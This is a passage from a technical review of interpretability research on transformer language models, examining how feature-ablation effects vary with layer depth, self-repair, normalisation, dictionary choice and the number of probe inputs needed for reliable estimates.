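direct effect = (v · u) / s

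total effect = direct effect + downstream response

The downstream response is the total amount by which ablation reduces the contributions to the right answer from all components after the ablation layer. It is negative if these components contribute more on balance after the ablation.

The first formula doesn't depend on the layer, so if v is the same vector at layers 5 and 20, its direct effect is the same at both. Any difference between the two ablations must come from the downstream response. If the researcher removes v after layer 5, layers 6 to 20 run without the feature, whereas if she removes it after layer 20, those layers have already run with the feature present and their outputs stay in the stream. It therefore also matters whether "layer 9" means the stream before or after that layer.

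A feature at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token, because only attention moves information between positions, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Its total effect comes entirely from how downstream layers respond to it. Ablating the feature after the last attention layer therefore has no effect on that prediction, however important the feature was in earlier layers.

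### One direction removed at three depths

As an invented example, suppose a direction persists unchanged through the residual stream and directly adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit. A component in the middle of the model reads the direction and adds another 0.8. A backup component near the end adds 0.7 if the direction is missing from its input and nothing otherwise.

| Point of removal | Direct effect | Loss of the reader's contribution | Backup's repair | Measured drop |
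|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both components | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Between them | 1.0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| After both | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Ablating at the middle layer gives a small drop because the reader has already written its 0.8 and the backup can still compensate. The early and late drops are nearly equal only because the loss of 0.8 and the repair of 0.7 almost cancel at the early layer. Another feature with a drop of 0.5 at every layer would rank above this one at the middle layer and below it at the other two.

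The order of the components matters too. If the backup came before the reader, and its output went straight to the logits, the three drops would be 1.1, 1.8 and 1.0. The middle layer would then give the largest drop instead of the smallest. So these mechanisms need not make effects steadily grow or shrink with depth.

### Readers and copies

Features written by early layers affect the model's output mainly through the later components that read them. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, had large total effects but almost no direct effect. For the last layers, the direct effect made up nearly all of the total effect.

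After a component has read a feature, its output may carry the same information in another form, so ablating the feature at a later layer leaves that copy intact. In the indirect object identification task, for example, information about each name starts at that name's token, and attention heads then copy the correct name to the last token. Removing the information at the name's token can affect this copying only if it happens before those heads run.

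Copies can also exist within a single layer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues that a dictionary may spread one piece of information over several features, so ablating one of them leaves the rest in place and understates the group's effect. It therefore favours steering, which adds a feature's direction to the stream instead of removing it. Steering avoids the problem of leftover copies, but it shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour, not that the model used that direction on the original input.

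Munigety uses redundancy to explain why removing fifteen name features lowered GPT-2 small's average logit difference by only about a tenth. This small drop is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because the fifteen ablations mostly affect different prompts. The single-feature results are stronger evidence because, even on prompts with a feature's own name as the answer, removing that feature lowered the average logit difference by less than a fifth. Other features or pathways must therefore supply most of the rest.

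### Self-repair in layers and heads

The backup in the worked example is a case of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for what an ablation removed. McGrath and colleagues made the first broad measurement of self-repair, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They resample-ablated the attention or feedforward part of one layer at a time, drawing on 15 alternative prompts, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

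In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more to the model's preferred answer. This response is called the Hydra effect. Some late feedforward layers that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer also lowered it less after an ablation. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where both were strongest. At layer 23, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. In early layers, the two were only weakly related.

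Earlier researchers suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with a million tokens of text for most of them. Their measure is

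self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied between tokens, from hardly any to more than the head's direct effect. In the latter case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A few neurons in the last feedforward layer often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

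### Backup or eraser?

A total effect can be small even when no backup has compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount x to a logit and a later one that reads it and subtracts 0.7x. If x is 1.0, removing the first component's output before the later one runs also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The logit falls by the full 1.0 if the output is removed after the later component has run, because the subtraction remains.

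These figures match the lower two rows of the worked example, but they mean something different. The backup contributes nothing in the clean run, so the feature supplies the full 1.0 and the drop of 0.3 understates its contribution. An eraser leaves only 0.3 of the original 1.0 in the clean output, so the drop of 0.3 is the feature's net contribution and the drop of 1.0 overstates it. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the later component already works against the answer in the clean run.

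Two studies from 2026 suggest that much self-repair is of the eraser kind. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed. The contributions followed a simple rule:

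contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The constant "own" is what the later component contributes at the halfway point, and γ is its fixed sensitivity to the signal. For 68 of the 81 components, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the verdict as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. A counterweight follows the same rule with or without an ablation, so the signal was already lowering its contribution, and weakening the signal reduces that effect.

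This challenges Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. The straight lines also predicted intermediate steps that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers chose the 81 candidates because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The share of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or candidates.

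The rule may also explain some of the noise. Zero ablation sets λ to a different value on each pair of statements. If a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one, the halfway point is 8, and setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −4. With activations of 10 and 9, it corresponds to λ = −19. Both values are far outside the range between −1 and 1 in which the rule holds. This should be less of a problem for sparse features, because zeroing a feature with activations of 10 and 0 gives λ = −1.

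The other study, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, breaks self-repair into parts for the indirect object identification task. After the researchers remove the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, the remaining harm H, meaning the drop in the logit difference, is

H = D − R − B − N

D is the removed heads' direct contribution. R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. B is the net change in all other heads and feedforward layers, and N comes from the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair: 0.32 from reduced suppression (R), 0.51 from other components (B) and about 0.14 from normalisation (N).

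Gupta and colleagues also directly tested whether these responses hide the damage. In Pythia-1B, they removed heads with a direct contribution of about 0.80 logits, and the logit difference rose by 0.23. When they repeated the removal while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.82, close to the removed heads' direct contribution. Ablating at a layer after the responding heads should have a similar effect, because heads that have already run cannot respond.

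The amount of repair also depends on the model. Removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits left Pythia-410M 0.05 above its clean logit difference but lowered Pythia-12B's by 0.38. A feature could therefore have a much larger ablation effect in the bigger model even if it contributed the same amount directly in both.

These experiments ablate layers, heads, neurons or directions in the weights, but not dictionary features, and McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question. Counterweights are the closest evidence, since they respond to changes in single neurons. Later components that react to a missing head would probably also react to a missing feature that carried the same signal, though the size of the reaction could differ.

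### Normalisation

One response remains even after the last layer. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length. An ablation that shortens the stream reduces this factor, and everything left in the stream then counts for more. With S as the factor in the clean run and S′ as the factor after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

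change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. This repair would be smaller for a logit difference, because the first term scales with the difference instead of the full logit. With a difference of 4, it would add 0.08.

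Rushing and Nanda checked whether ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M raised or lowered the scaling factor, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component comes after those heads in this model.

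Estimates of how much normalisation matters vary widely. Rushing and Nanda found that it made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication. In GPT-2 XL, as described above, normalisation supplied about a seventh of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 30% is a share of the direct effect and the other two are shares of the repair. The interventions also differed: removing a component's output usually shortens the stream, but Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation for the value from a matching statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

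The same kind of rescaling happens inside the model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes the standard design, in which every attention and feedforward component takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. The effect of an early ablation therefore passes through many rescalings, each of which slightly changes the next component's input, while the effect of an ablation after the last layer passes through only one.

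### The growing stream

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L. The length is therefore about √L, or 2 after 4 layers and 6 after 36. Growth is faster when the layers' outputs partly point the same way as the stream. If the outputs line up closely with the stream, growth can be roughly linear, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026).

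Removing a vector of fixed length from the residual stream takes away a smaller share of the stream at a later layer. Later components read the stream after normalisation, so a late removal changes their input less, and they usually respond less.

As the residual stream grows, downstream layers respond less to a late removal, but the removal's direct effect on the logits does not shrink. The model divides by the stream's length at the end, so removing a given vector of length 1 has the same direct effect whichever layer the researcher chose.

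This comparison also assumes that removals have a fixed size, which may not be true of real features. Because the stream is longer at later layers, those layers have to write longer vectors to have the same influence, and *Learning in Compact Spaces* expects that they will. Features at those layers could then have larger activations, so removing one would take away as large a share of the stream as at earlier layers. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found a sharp drop near the middle of the model, with larger contributions again in the last few layers.

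### How long does a feature persist?

The worked example assumes that the direction stays in the stream unchanged, but it often doesn't. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, what each layer added tended to point partly opposite to what the layer before it had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

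*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) proposes a less selective mechanism. Many current models have gated feedforward layers, in which one part of each neuron controls how much of its input passes through. A closed gate still passes a small negative multiple of the input. Many neurons write along the direction they read, so they subtract a little of that direction when their gates are closed. Averaged over directions, the next feedforward layer cancels 15% to 46% of whatever is in the residual stream, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions.

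They found that the cancellation was not specific to the previous layer's actual output. The next layer cancelled that output less than it cancelled the same layer's output from a different token. They also continued training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02. The same training with an unchanged gate left it at −0.17. This is good evidence that leaky gates cause the opposition in that model, and it weakens the case for selective rejection.

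Because of this cancellation, the next layer can shrink the gap that an ablation leaves. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units and the next layer normally cancels 30% of it. If a researcher removes the 10 units, the next layer no longer subtracts its 3, so the stream ends up only 7 units short. One layer later, the clean stream contains only 7 units of the feature, so a researcher who measures the activation again there and removes 7 units creates the same gap. Removing the original 10 would subtract more than the stream contains and make the later layer look more sensitive.

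### Does a small effect mean an unimportant feature?

McGrath and colleagues warn that a component with a small ablation effect may still be important, and suggest that important components may be more likely to have others that compensate for them. The experiment with Pythia-1B supports this warning, because a researcher who looked only at the total effect would have concluded that the name-copying heads were slightly harmful.

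Backups are also easy to miss, because ablating one component at a time shows little of what a backup can do while the components it backs up are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 attention heads in GPT-2 small, eight of which were known backups for the indirect object identification task. Ranking the heads by their individual ablation effects separated the backups from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much each head's effect grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

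Rushing and Nanda are less worried, at least about finding which components belong to a circuit. They argue that repair is usually incomplete, and that a few components matter so much more than the others that they would stand out even if ablation understated their effects considerably. The risk is greatest for borderline components and for tasks where repair is complete or excessive. Their argument is less reassuring for someone ranking thousands of features, many of which will have similar effects, and it does not cover cases like Pythia-1B.

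A better defence of the total effect is that it measures what someone needs to know if they plan to suppress a behaviour by removing a feature at a given layer: what the model will do afterwards, with every backup and rescaling included. In the worked example, removing the direction between the reader and the backup produces a drop of 0.3, so the direct effect of 1.0 would be a poor forecast. But the total effect applies as a forecast only to that layer and to similar inputs, and only if the person removes nothing else. Removing the backup as well would bring the drop back up to 1.0.

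A researcher can find out what a feature contributes in the intact model by measuring the drop at several layers and looking at the differences. Moving the ablation from before the reader to after it reduces the drop from 1.1 to 0.3, and the difference is the reader's 0.8. Moving it past the backup raises the drop from 0.3 to 1.0, and the difference is the backup's 0.7. In a real model, each difference mixes the responses of all the components between the two layers, and it can be interpreted only if the removed contribution is still present at both.

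## How much do measured effects vary with depth?

Published average effects differ between a model's early and late layers by factors of about 3 to 30. Nearly all of these comparisons are between different features, because researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer. The worked example with the reader and the backup instead concerned the effect of removing the same direction at different layers.

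These two questions can have opposite answers. In the invented example below, one feature detects a word in the input and another predicts a word in the output. Each appears in only two of the three layers' dictionaries.

| Drop in logit when ablated | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting feature | 0.04 | 0.02 | absent |
| Predicting feature | absent | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average for the layer | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

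The layer average grows fivefold with depth, yet each feature has a smaller effect at the later of its two layers.

### Moving one direction between layers

Few experiments change only the layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) comes close. It used a four-layer Mamba model, which has a running state instead of attention, on a bracket-matching task. It trained a linear probe at each layer and then removed the direction the probe relied on. The probes were perfectly accurate at both layer 2 and layer 3, but removing the direction cut task accuracy by a relative 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Moving by one layer can therefore make the effect disappear, at least in a tiny model. However, each layer had its own fitted direction, so the two removals targeted the same information but may not have subtracted the same vector.

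Some steering experiments move a single direction from one layer to another. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took features from a dictionary trained at layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and added them at layer 33, where the results were clearer. The paper suggests this may be because an earlier edit gives more of the model a chance to process and correct it. *CBMAS* (2026) reports that adding a bias direction at layer 1 produced a smooth response at layer 6, while adding it at layer 0 produced a noisier one. These are steering results, so neither gives the size of an ablation effect.

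Another approach is to remove a direction at every layer, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this with a direction fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer model. On two sets of 50 responses, the number showing the behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. When a random direction was removed instead, the numbers were 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the fitted direction affects the behaviour, but it can't show at which layers.

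Researchers can also follow dictionary features through the model. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched features in Gemma-2-2B by the similarity of their directions. Removing a feature's closest match at an earlier point switched off the later feature much more often than removing a random one of the five closest matches. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found that ablating a feature had larger effects on the next layer's features when they were more similar to it. Both experiments measure the effect on another feature, so they don't show how the effect on the model's output changes with the layer.

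### Single-token features at every depth

The most extensive comparison between layers' features comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features tied to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan", because it is clear which output to check: the logit of that word. Their six models are GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The dictionaries come from three families:

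- GemmaScope, Google's dictionaries for the Gemma models, which Cho and colleagues group with an older set for GPT-2 small.
- LlamaScope, which they used for the Llama and DeepSeek models.
- BatchTopK, a set of community dictionaries for two of the Gemma models, trained with a fixed budget of active features per batch of text.

A feature was selected for ablation if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the closest token embedding, and if the gap between that similarity and the second highest was in the top 1% for that layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, this selected 51 to 157 of the 16,384 features in each layer.

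They then zero-ablated one feature at a time, leaving the reconstruction error in place, on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens of web text (about 524,000 tokens). They measured the change in the logit of the feature's own word, averaged over the positions where the feature was active, and excluded features active at fewer than five positions. The controls were random features from the same dictionary, with a typical activation within a factor of two of the tested feature's, measured at the same positions and on the same word.

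Tests on seven combinations of model and dictionary covered every available layer, 208 in all. Tests on GPT-2 small covered only the first layer. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

A feature can easily have a larger effect than these controls, because a random feature has no special connection with the word and may be inactive at the positions tested, even when its typical activation is matched. In two of the seven combinations, the median control effect was zero to five decimal places. The 178 significant layers show that these features affect their own words more than unrelated features do, but not that the effects are large. For Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the median change over all features was only −0.0024 logits. The averages below are much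 larger because a minority of features have strong effects.

| Model and dictionary | Significant layers | Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |

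The damage grows with depth by about 13-fold and 30-fold in Gemma-2-2B, but only three- to fourfold in Gemma-3-1B. The increase isn't always steady. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean change is −0.230 at layer 1, −0.006 at layer 8, −0.616 at layer 39 and −0.219 at the last layer, 41, so testing only layers 1 and 41 would show no increase.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite trend. The published layer means average to a drop of about 0.76 logits in the first quarter of its layers, 0.69 in each of the two middle quarters and 0.32 in the last. The largest mean drop, 1.83 logits, is at layer 1. Cho and colleagues state as a general finding that damage to the output increases with depth, but every correlation they give for it comes from a Gemma model.

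They also ran a harder control, which bears on this reversal. They compared single-token features with the other features whose directions came closest to the same word's embedding. These are the mean logit changes in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Single-token features | Closest other features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 | −0.590 |
| 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 | −0.289 |
| 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 | −0.637 |
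| 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 | −0.187 |

In Llama, more than two thirds of the large effect at layer 1 also appears in the controls, and subtracting the controls' effects leaves no steady trend across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect still increases with depth after the same subtraction, from 0.006 at layer 1 to 0.147 at layer 18 and 0.440 at layer 24. The Llama controls were poorly matched to the features, as their cosine similarity with the word's embedding typically differed from the features' by 0.51. Better-matched controls might change the pattern across Llama's layers again.

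### Damage to the output or to later layers?

Cho and colleagues also measured what each ablation did inside the model. They applied the unembedding step to the residual stream at later layers (the logit lens) to see how strongly each layer already predicted the feature's word. By this measure, early ablations in the Gemma models caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones, although they did less damage to the final output.

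The size of this reversal is doubtful, because early layers have more layers after them. If the totals are sums over all later layers, an ablation in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about seven to nine times as many layers to disrupt as one in the last quarter. That difference alone could explain the ratios of about 7 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B and about 4 and 7 for Gemma-3-1B, but the ratio of 16 for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B is clearly too high.

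*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* supports the same pattern with a measure that avoids this problem. The researchers skipped one whole layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten maths problems, then looked at each later layer separately:

relative change = ‖contribution before − contribution after‖ / ‖contribution before‖

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers contributed, whereas skipping one in the first half changed it a lot. But layers in both halves were about equally important for the output probabilities. Each effect was measured as the largest value over tokens and prompts.

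In another version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed these later predictions much less than skipping one in the first half, whereas the effect had been roughly level with depth when the measurement included the current token. Whole layers are much larger than features, so this result doesn't predict how a single feature's effect varies with depth. It does show that researchers could reach different conclusions about which layers matter depending on whether they measure effects on the next word or on the rest of the passage.

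*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping early layers usually changed later computation more than skipping late ones. But several of these models had a second region of weak effects near the start of the network.

### The choice of dictionary

In Gemma-3-1B, 35% of layers had a significant effect with GemmaScope and 72% did with BatchTopK, on the same text and with the same procedure. The average effect in the last quarter of layers was also about five times as large with BatchTopK, which makes it easier to detect.

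Measured effects can differ as much between dictionaries at one layer as between layers. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues tested dictionaries that keep exactly k features active on each token. The mean logit change was −0.036 with 100 active features and −0.152 with 25. With GemmaScope at the same layer, it was about −0.009. The largest change is about 17 times the smallest, a bigger ratio than the 13-fold increase from early to late layers within GemmaScope.

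Some of this variation arises because each dictionary yields features for different words. To control for this, Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a feature for the same word at the same layer of the same model. On average, the word fell 278 places in the model's ranking of all tokens with BatchTopK and 196 with GemmaScope. The gap was wider in layers 0 to 18, at 324 against 112, and the two families converged in later layers. The choice of dictionary therefore affects how the measured effect changes with depth, as well as its size. Individual cases can differ even more. At layer 22, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", changed its logit by −0.38 with GemmaScope and −2.72 with BatchTopK.

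Cho and colleagues tested whether the activation function, the rule that decides which features are active, explains the gap. On 142 matched words at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared TopK, the fixed-number rule described above, with JumpReLU, the threshold rule that GemmaScope uses. The words fell 311 places with JumpReLU and 200 with TopK, the opposite of what the comparison between families would suggest. They conclude that the rest of the training recipe probably matters. The readout also matters, since TopK usually did more damage than JumpReLU in their logit results for dictionaries of the same kinds.

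The paper counts a feature as recovered if, after its ablation, the word's average rank is either no worse than twice what it was before or is 5 or better. By this definition, 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features recovered, compared with 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma-2 models. The rank was measured at the ablated layer itself, so self-repair by later layers can't explain the recovery. The result suggests that the rest of the residual stream still contained enough information to identify the word, and the paper calls the LlamaScope features locally redundant.

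The features may not be redundant for the output. Ablating a LlamaScope feature in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the final logit of its word by a median of 0.374, far more than in any other combination. Measuring recovery by rank can also miss damage. A word that starts at rank 70,000 would have to fall past rank 140,000 to count as not recovered, which is impossible because Llama-3.1-8B has only about 128,000 tokens. The published averages don't show how often this happens.

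Cho and colleagues describe GemmaScope, BatchTopK and LlamaScope features as behaving differently on the same base model, but they tested LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, never on a Gemma model. The LlamaScope difference could therefore come from the model, the dictionary or both. The comparisons between GemmaScope and BatchTopK are more convincing because both were tested on shared models.

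### Gradient scores that fall with depth

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, found a trend in the other direction on Gemma-2-2B, with GemmaScope dictionaries of the same size. They didn't ablate each feature. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

score of feature f = average of |a_f × ∂L/∂a_f|

The gradient ∂L/∂a_f measures how quickly the readout L would change if the feature's activation changed slightly. Multiplying it by the full activation predicts the effect of removing the feature, assuming the slope stays constant down to zero. This takes much less compute than running the model once per feature. Sarkar and Deka used KL divergence at the last token only as the readout, on 200 pieces of general text of up to 512 tokens each.

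A separate threshold at each of eight layers let through the top 2% of features. The threshold fell from 0.000227 at layer 1 to 0.0000113 at layer 23, a factor of 20. Every layer had 328 features above its threshold because that is 2% of 16,384. The paper acknowledges that this count is constant by construction, so it isn't evidence that each layer has the same number of important features.

The falling threshold shows that a fixed cut-off would select many more features at early layers than at late ones. One of the paper's captions incorrectly places the risk of overcounting in late layers. The falling threshold is much weaker evidence that real ablation effects fall 20-fold.

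One problem is that the readout, KL, has a slope of zero at the clean run. As *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* points out, a gradient estimate made there is therefore zero for every feature, whatever its true effect. Sarkar and Deka give a general formula that would avoid this problem by taking the gradient at a second, altered run. They don't explain how they altered ordinary text to produce that run, so it is hard to tell which intervention the scores approximate.

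Their own checks also suggest caution. For 1,000 features at layer 12, the scores ranked features much as exact activation patching did (correlation 0.838), but agreed less with zero ablation (0.36) and mean ablation (0.19, not clearly different from zero). They report no such check at layer 1 or layer 23. The constant-slope assumption could be less accurate at layer 1, because an edit there passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output.

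Thresholds also vary within a single layer. For layer 12, Sarkar and Deka give a threshold of 3.56 × 10⁻⁶ in one experiment, but their comparison with Gemma-2-9B implies a threshold of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the same layer and dictionary size. The second is more than 12 times the first, so much of the 20-fold decline across the eight layers could have come from something other than depth, unless every other setting was the same for all eight.

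If the decline is real, it need not contradict the increase that Cho and colleagues found in the same model. They measured the logit of one word at the positions where its feature was active, while Sarkar and Deka measured the whole distribution at the last token. A feature in an early layer can affect the last token from any token through attention, but a feature near the end of the model has few attention layers left through which to do so. If the scores include activations at earlier tokens, they should tend to fall with depth, as the effect on future tokens of skipping a layer did in Llama 3.1 70B.

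### What else changes with depth?

Cho and colleagues matched the size of their controls within each layer but not across layers. GemmaScope's directions all have length 1, so the length of an edit equals the feature's activation. If late features were typically 13 times as active as early ones, and effects grew in proportion to activation, the difference in activation alone would account for the 13-fold increase in Gemma-2-2B. Cho and colleagues showed that single-token features differed from controls even in the least active quarter, but the difference was greater in the most active quarter, so activation clearly matters. Dividing each effect by the length of the edit would help to separate the effect of activation from that of sensitivity.

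Removing a given vector has the same direct effect at every layer. Early features can therefore have smaller total effects on their words only if the removed vectors are shorter, if they point less towards the word's logit, or if later layers offset more of the direct effect. The published averages don't separate these explanations, and only the last concerns how the rest of the model responds to ablation at different layers.

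The kind of feature also changes with depth. Laptev and colleagues summarise earlier findings that features in early layers tend to represent low-level properties of words, while those in later layers are more abstract and guide the model's behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a related distinction between features that track the input and features that drive the output in the Gemma-2 models. Features that scored highly on driving the output were much more effective for steering.

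The readout that Cho and colleagues chose measures different things for features that detect a word and features that predict it. If a feature is active on the word "Manhattan", the readout is the logit for a second "Manhattan" immediately after the first, which the model rarely predicts. If a feature in a later layer is active just before the word, the same readout measures a prediction the model is making. They confirmed that every selected feature in Llama-3.1-8B was active on its own word at least once in the 4,096 sequences, but a feature could pass this test and still be active mostly elsewhere. An increase in measured effects with depth could therefore reflect a change from features that detect words to features that predict them.

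The mix of word types that features represent could have a similar effect. Across the six models, the average logit change was −0.522 for features representing numbers and −0.063 for those representing content nouns. Suppose an early layer had 10% number features and 90% noun features, while a late layer had equal shares of both. If the average for each type were the same in both layers, the mean logit drop would be 0.11 in the early layer and 0.29 in the late one.

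Single-token features are also unusual, making up at most about 1% of the features at each layer under the selection rule. A feature for a topic or a writing style has no single word whose logit could serve as its readout. Cho and colleagues argue that if causal roles vary between dictionaries even in this simple case, they probably vary at least as much for complex features. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect complex features to show the same trend with depth.

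The effects of other features could well vary differently with depth. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports 392 single-feature ablations in a time-series forecasting model, not a language model. The average increase in forecast error was largest at block 11, the middle of the three blocks tested, where it was 5.15, compared with 3.05 at block 5. The effects were more uniform at block 23.

Cho and colleagues' data could support a better comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, most features in the first two layers have no close match in the next layer, but fewer than 5% lack one at later transitions. Both GemmaScope and BatchTopK have a feature for the code token "operatorname" at 13 layers. Comparing its effect across those layers, on the same text and with the same readout, would keep the token fixed while the layer changed. If the feature's direction also stayed nearly the same, subtracting a vector of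 equal length at each layer would come much closer to measuring the effect of changing the ablation layer.

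## How many probe inputs does an estimate need?

The number of probe inputs needed to estimate an average ablation effect depends mainly on how much the effect varies between inputs and how often the feature is active. About 100 inputs can be enough to measure the average to within 10%, but a feature that is active in only one text out of a thousand can require several hundred thousand. The number of inputs also limits comparisons between layers or dictionaries, because two averages can differ through sampling error alone.

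### The standard error of an average effect

Let y_i be the readout on input i in the clean run and y′_i the readout with the ablation. The effect on that input is the paired difference d_i = y′_i − y_i. Its variance across inputs is

Var(d) = Var(y) + Var(y′) − 2 Cov(y, y′)

Running both versions on the same inputs makes the last term large. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, both with and without the ablation, and the two values have a correlation of 0.99. The variance of the paired difference is then 4 + 4 − 7.92 = 0.08. With different prompts for the clean and ablated runs, the variance would be 8, and the same precision would take 100 times as many prompts.

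Write s for the standard deviation of the effects. If the n inputs are independent, the variances of their effects add up, so the sum has variance ns² and the average has variance s²/n. The standard error of the average is therefore s/√n. Averages over many inputs are roughly normally distributed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

average effect ± 1.96 × s/√n

The part after the ± is the margin of error. To get a margin equal to a fraction r of the average effect, set 1.96 × s/√n equal to r times the average and solve for n:

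n = (1.96 × CV / r)²

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute average. These are the resulting numbers of inputs, rounded up:

| CV of the effect | Margin of 50% | Margin of 20% | Margin of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 25 | 97 |
| 1 | 16 | 97 | 385 |
| 2 | 62 | 385 | 1,537 |
| 3 | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin or doubling the CV requires four times as many inputs. The smallest entries are too low because the estimate of s is uncertain with few inputs. The multiplier has to rise from 1.96 to 2.26 for ten inputs and 2.78 for five.

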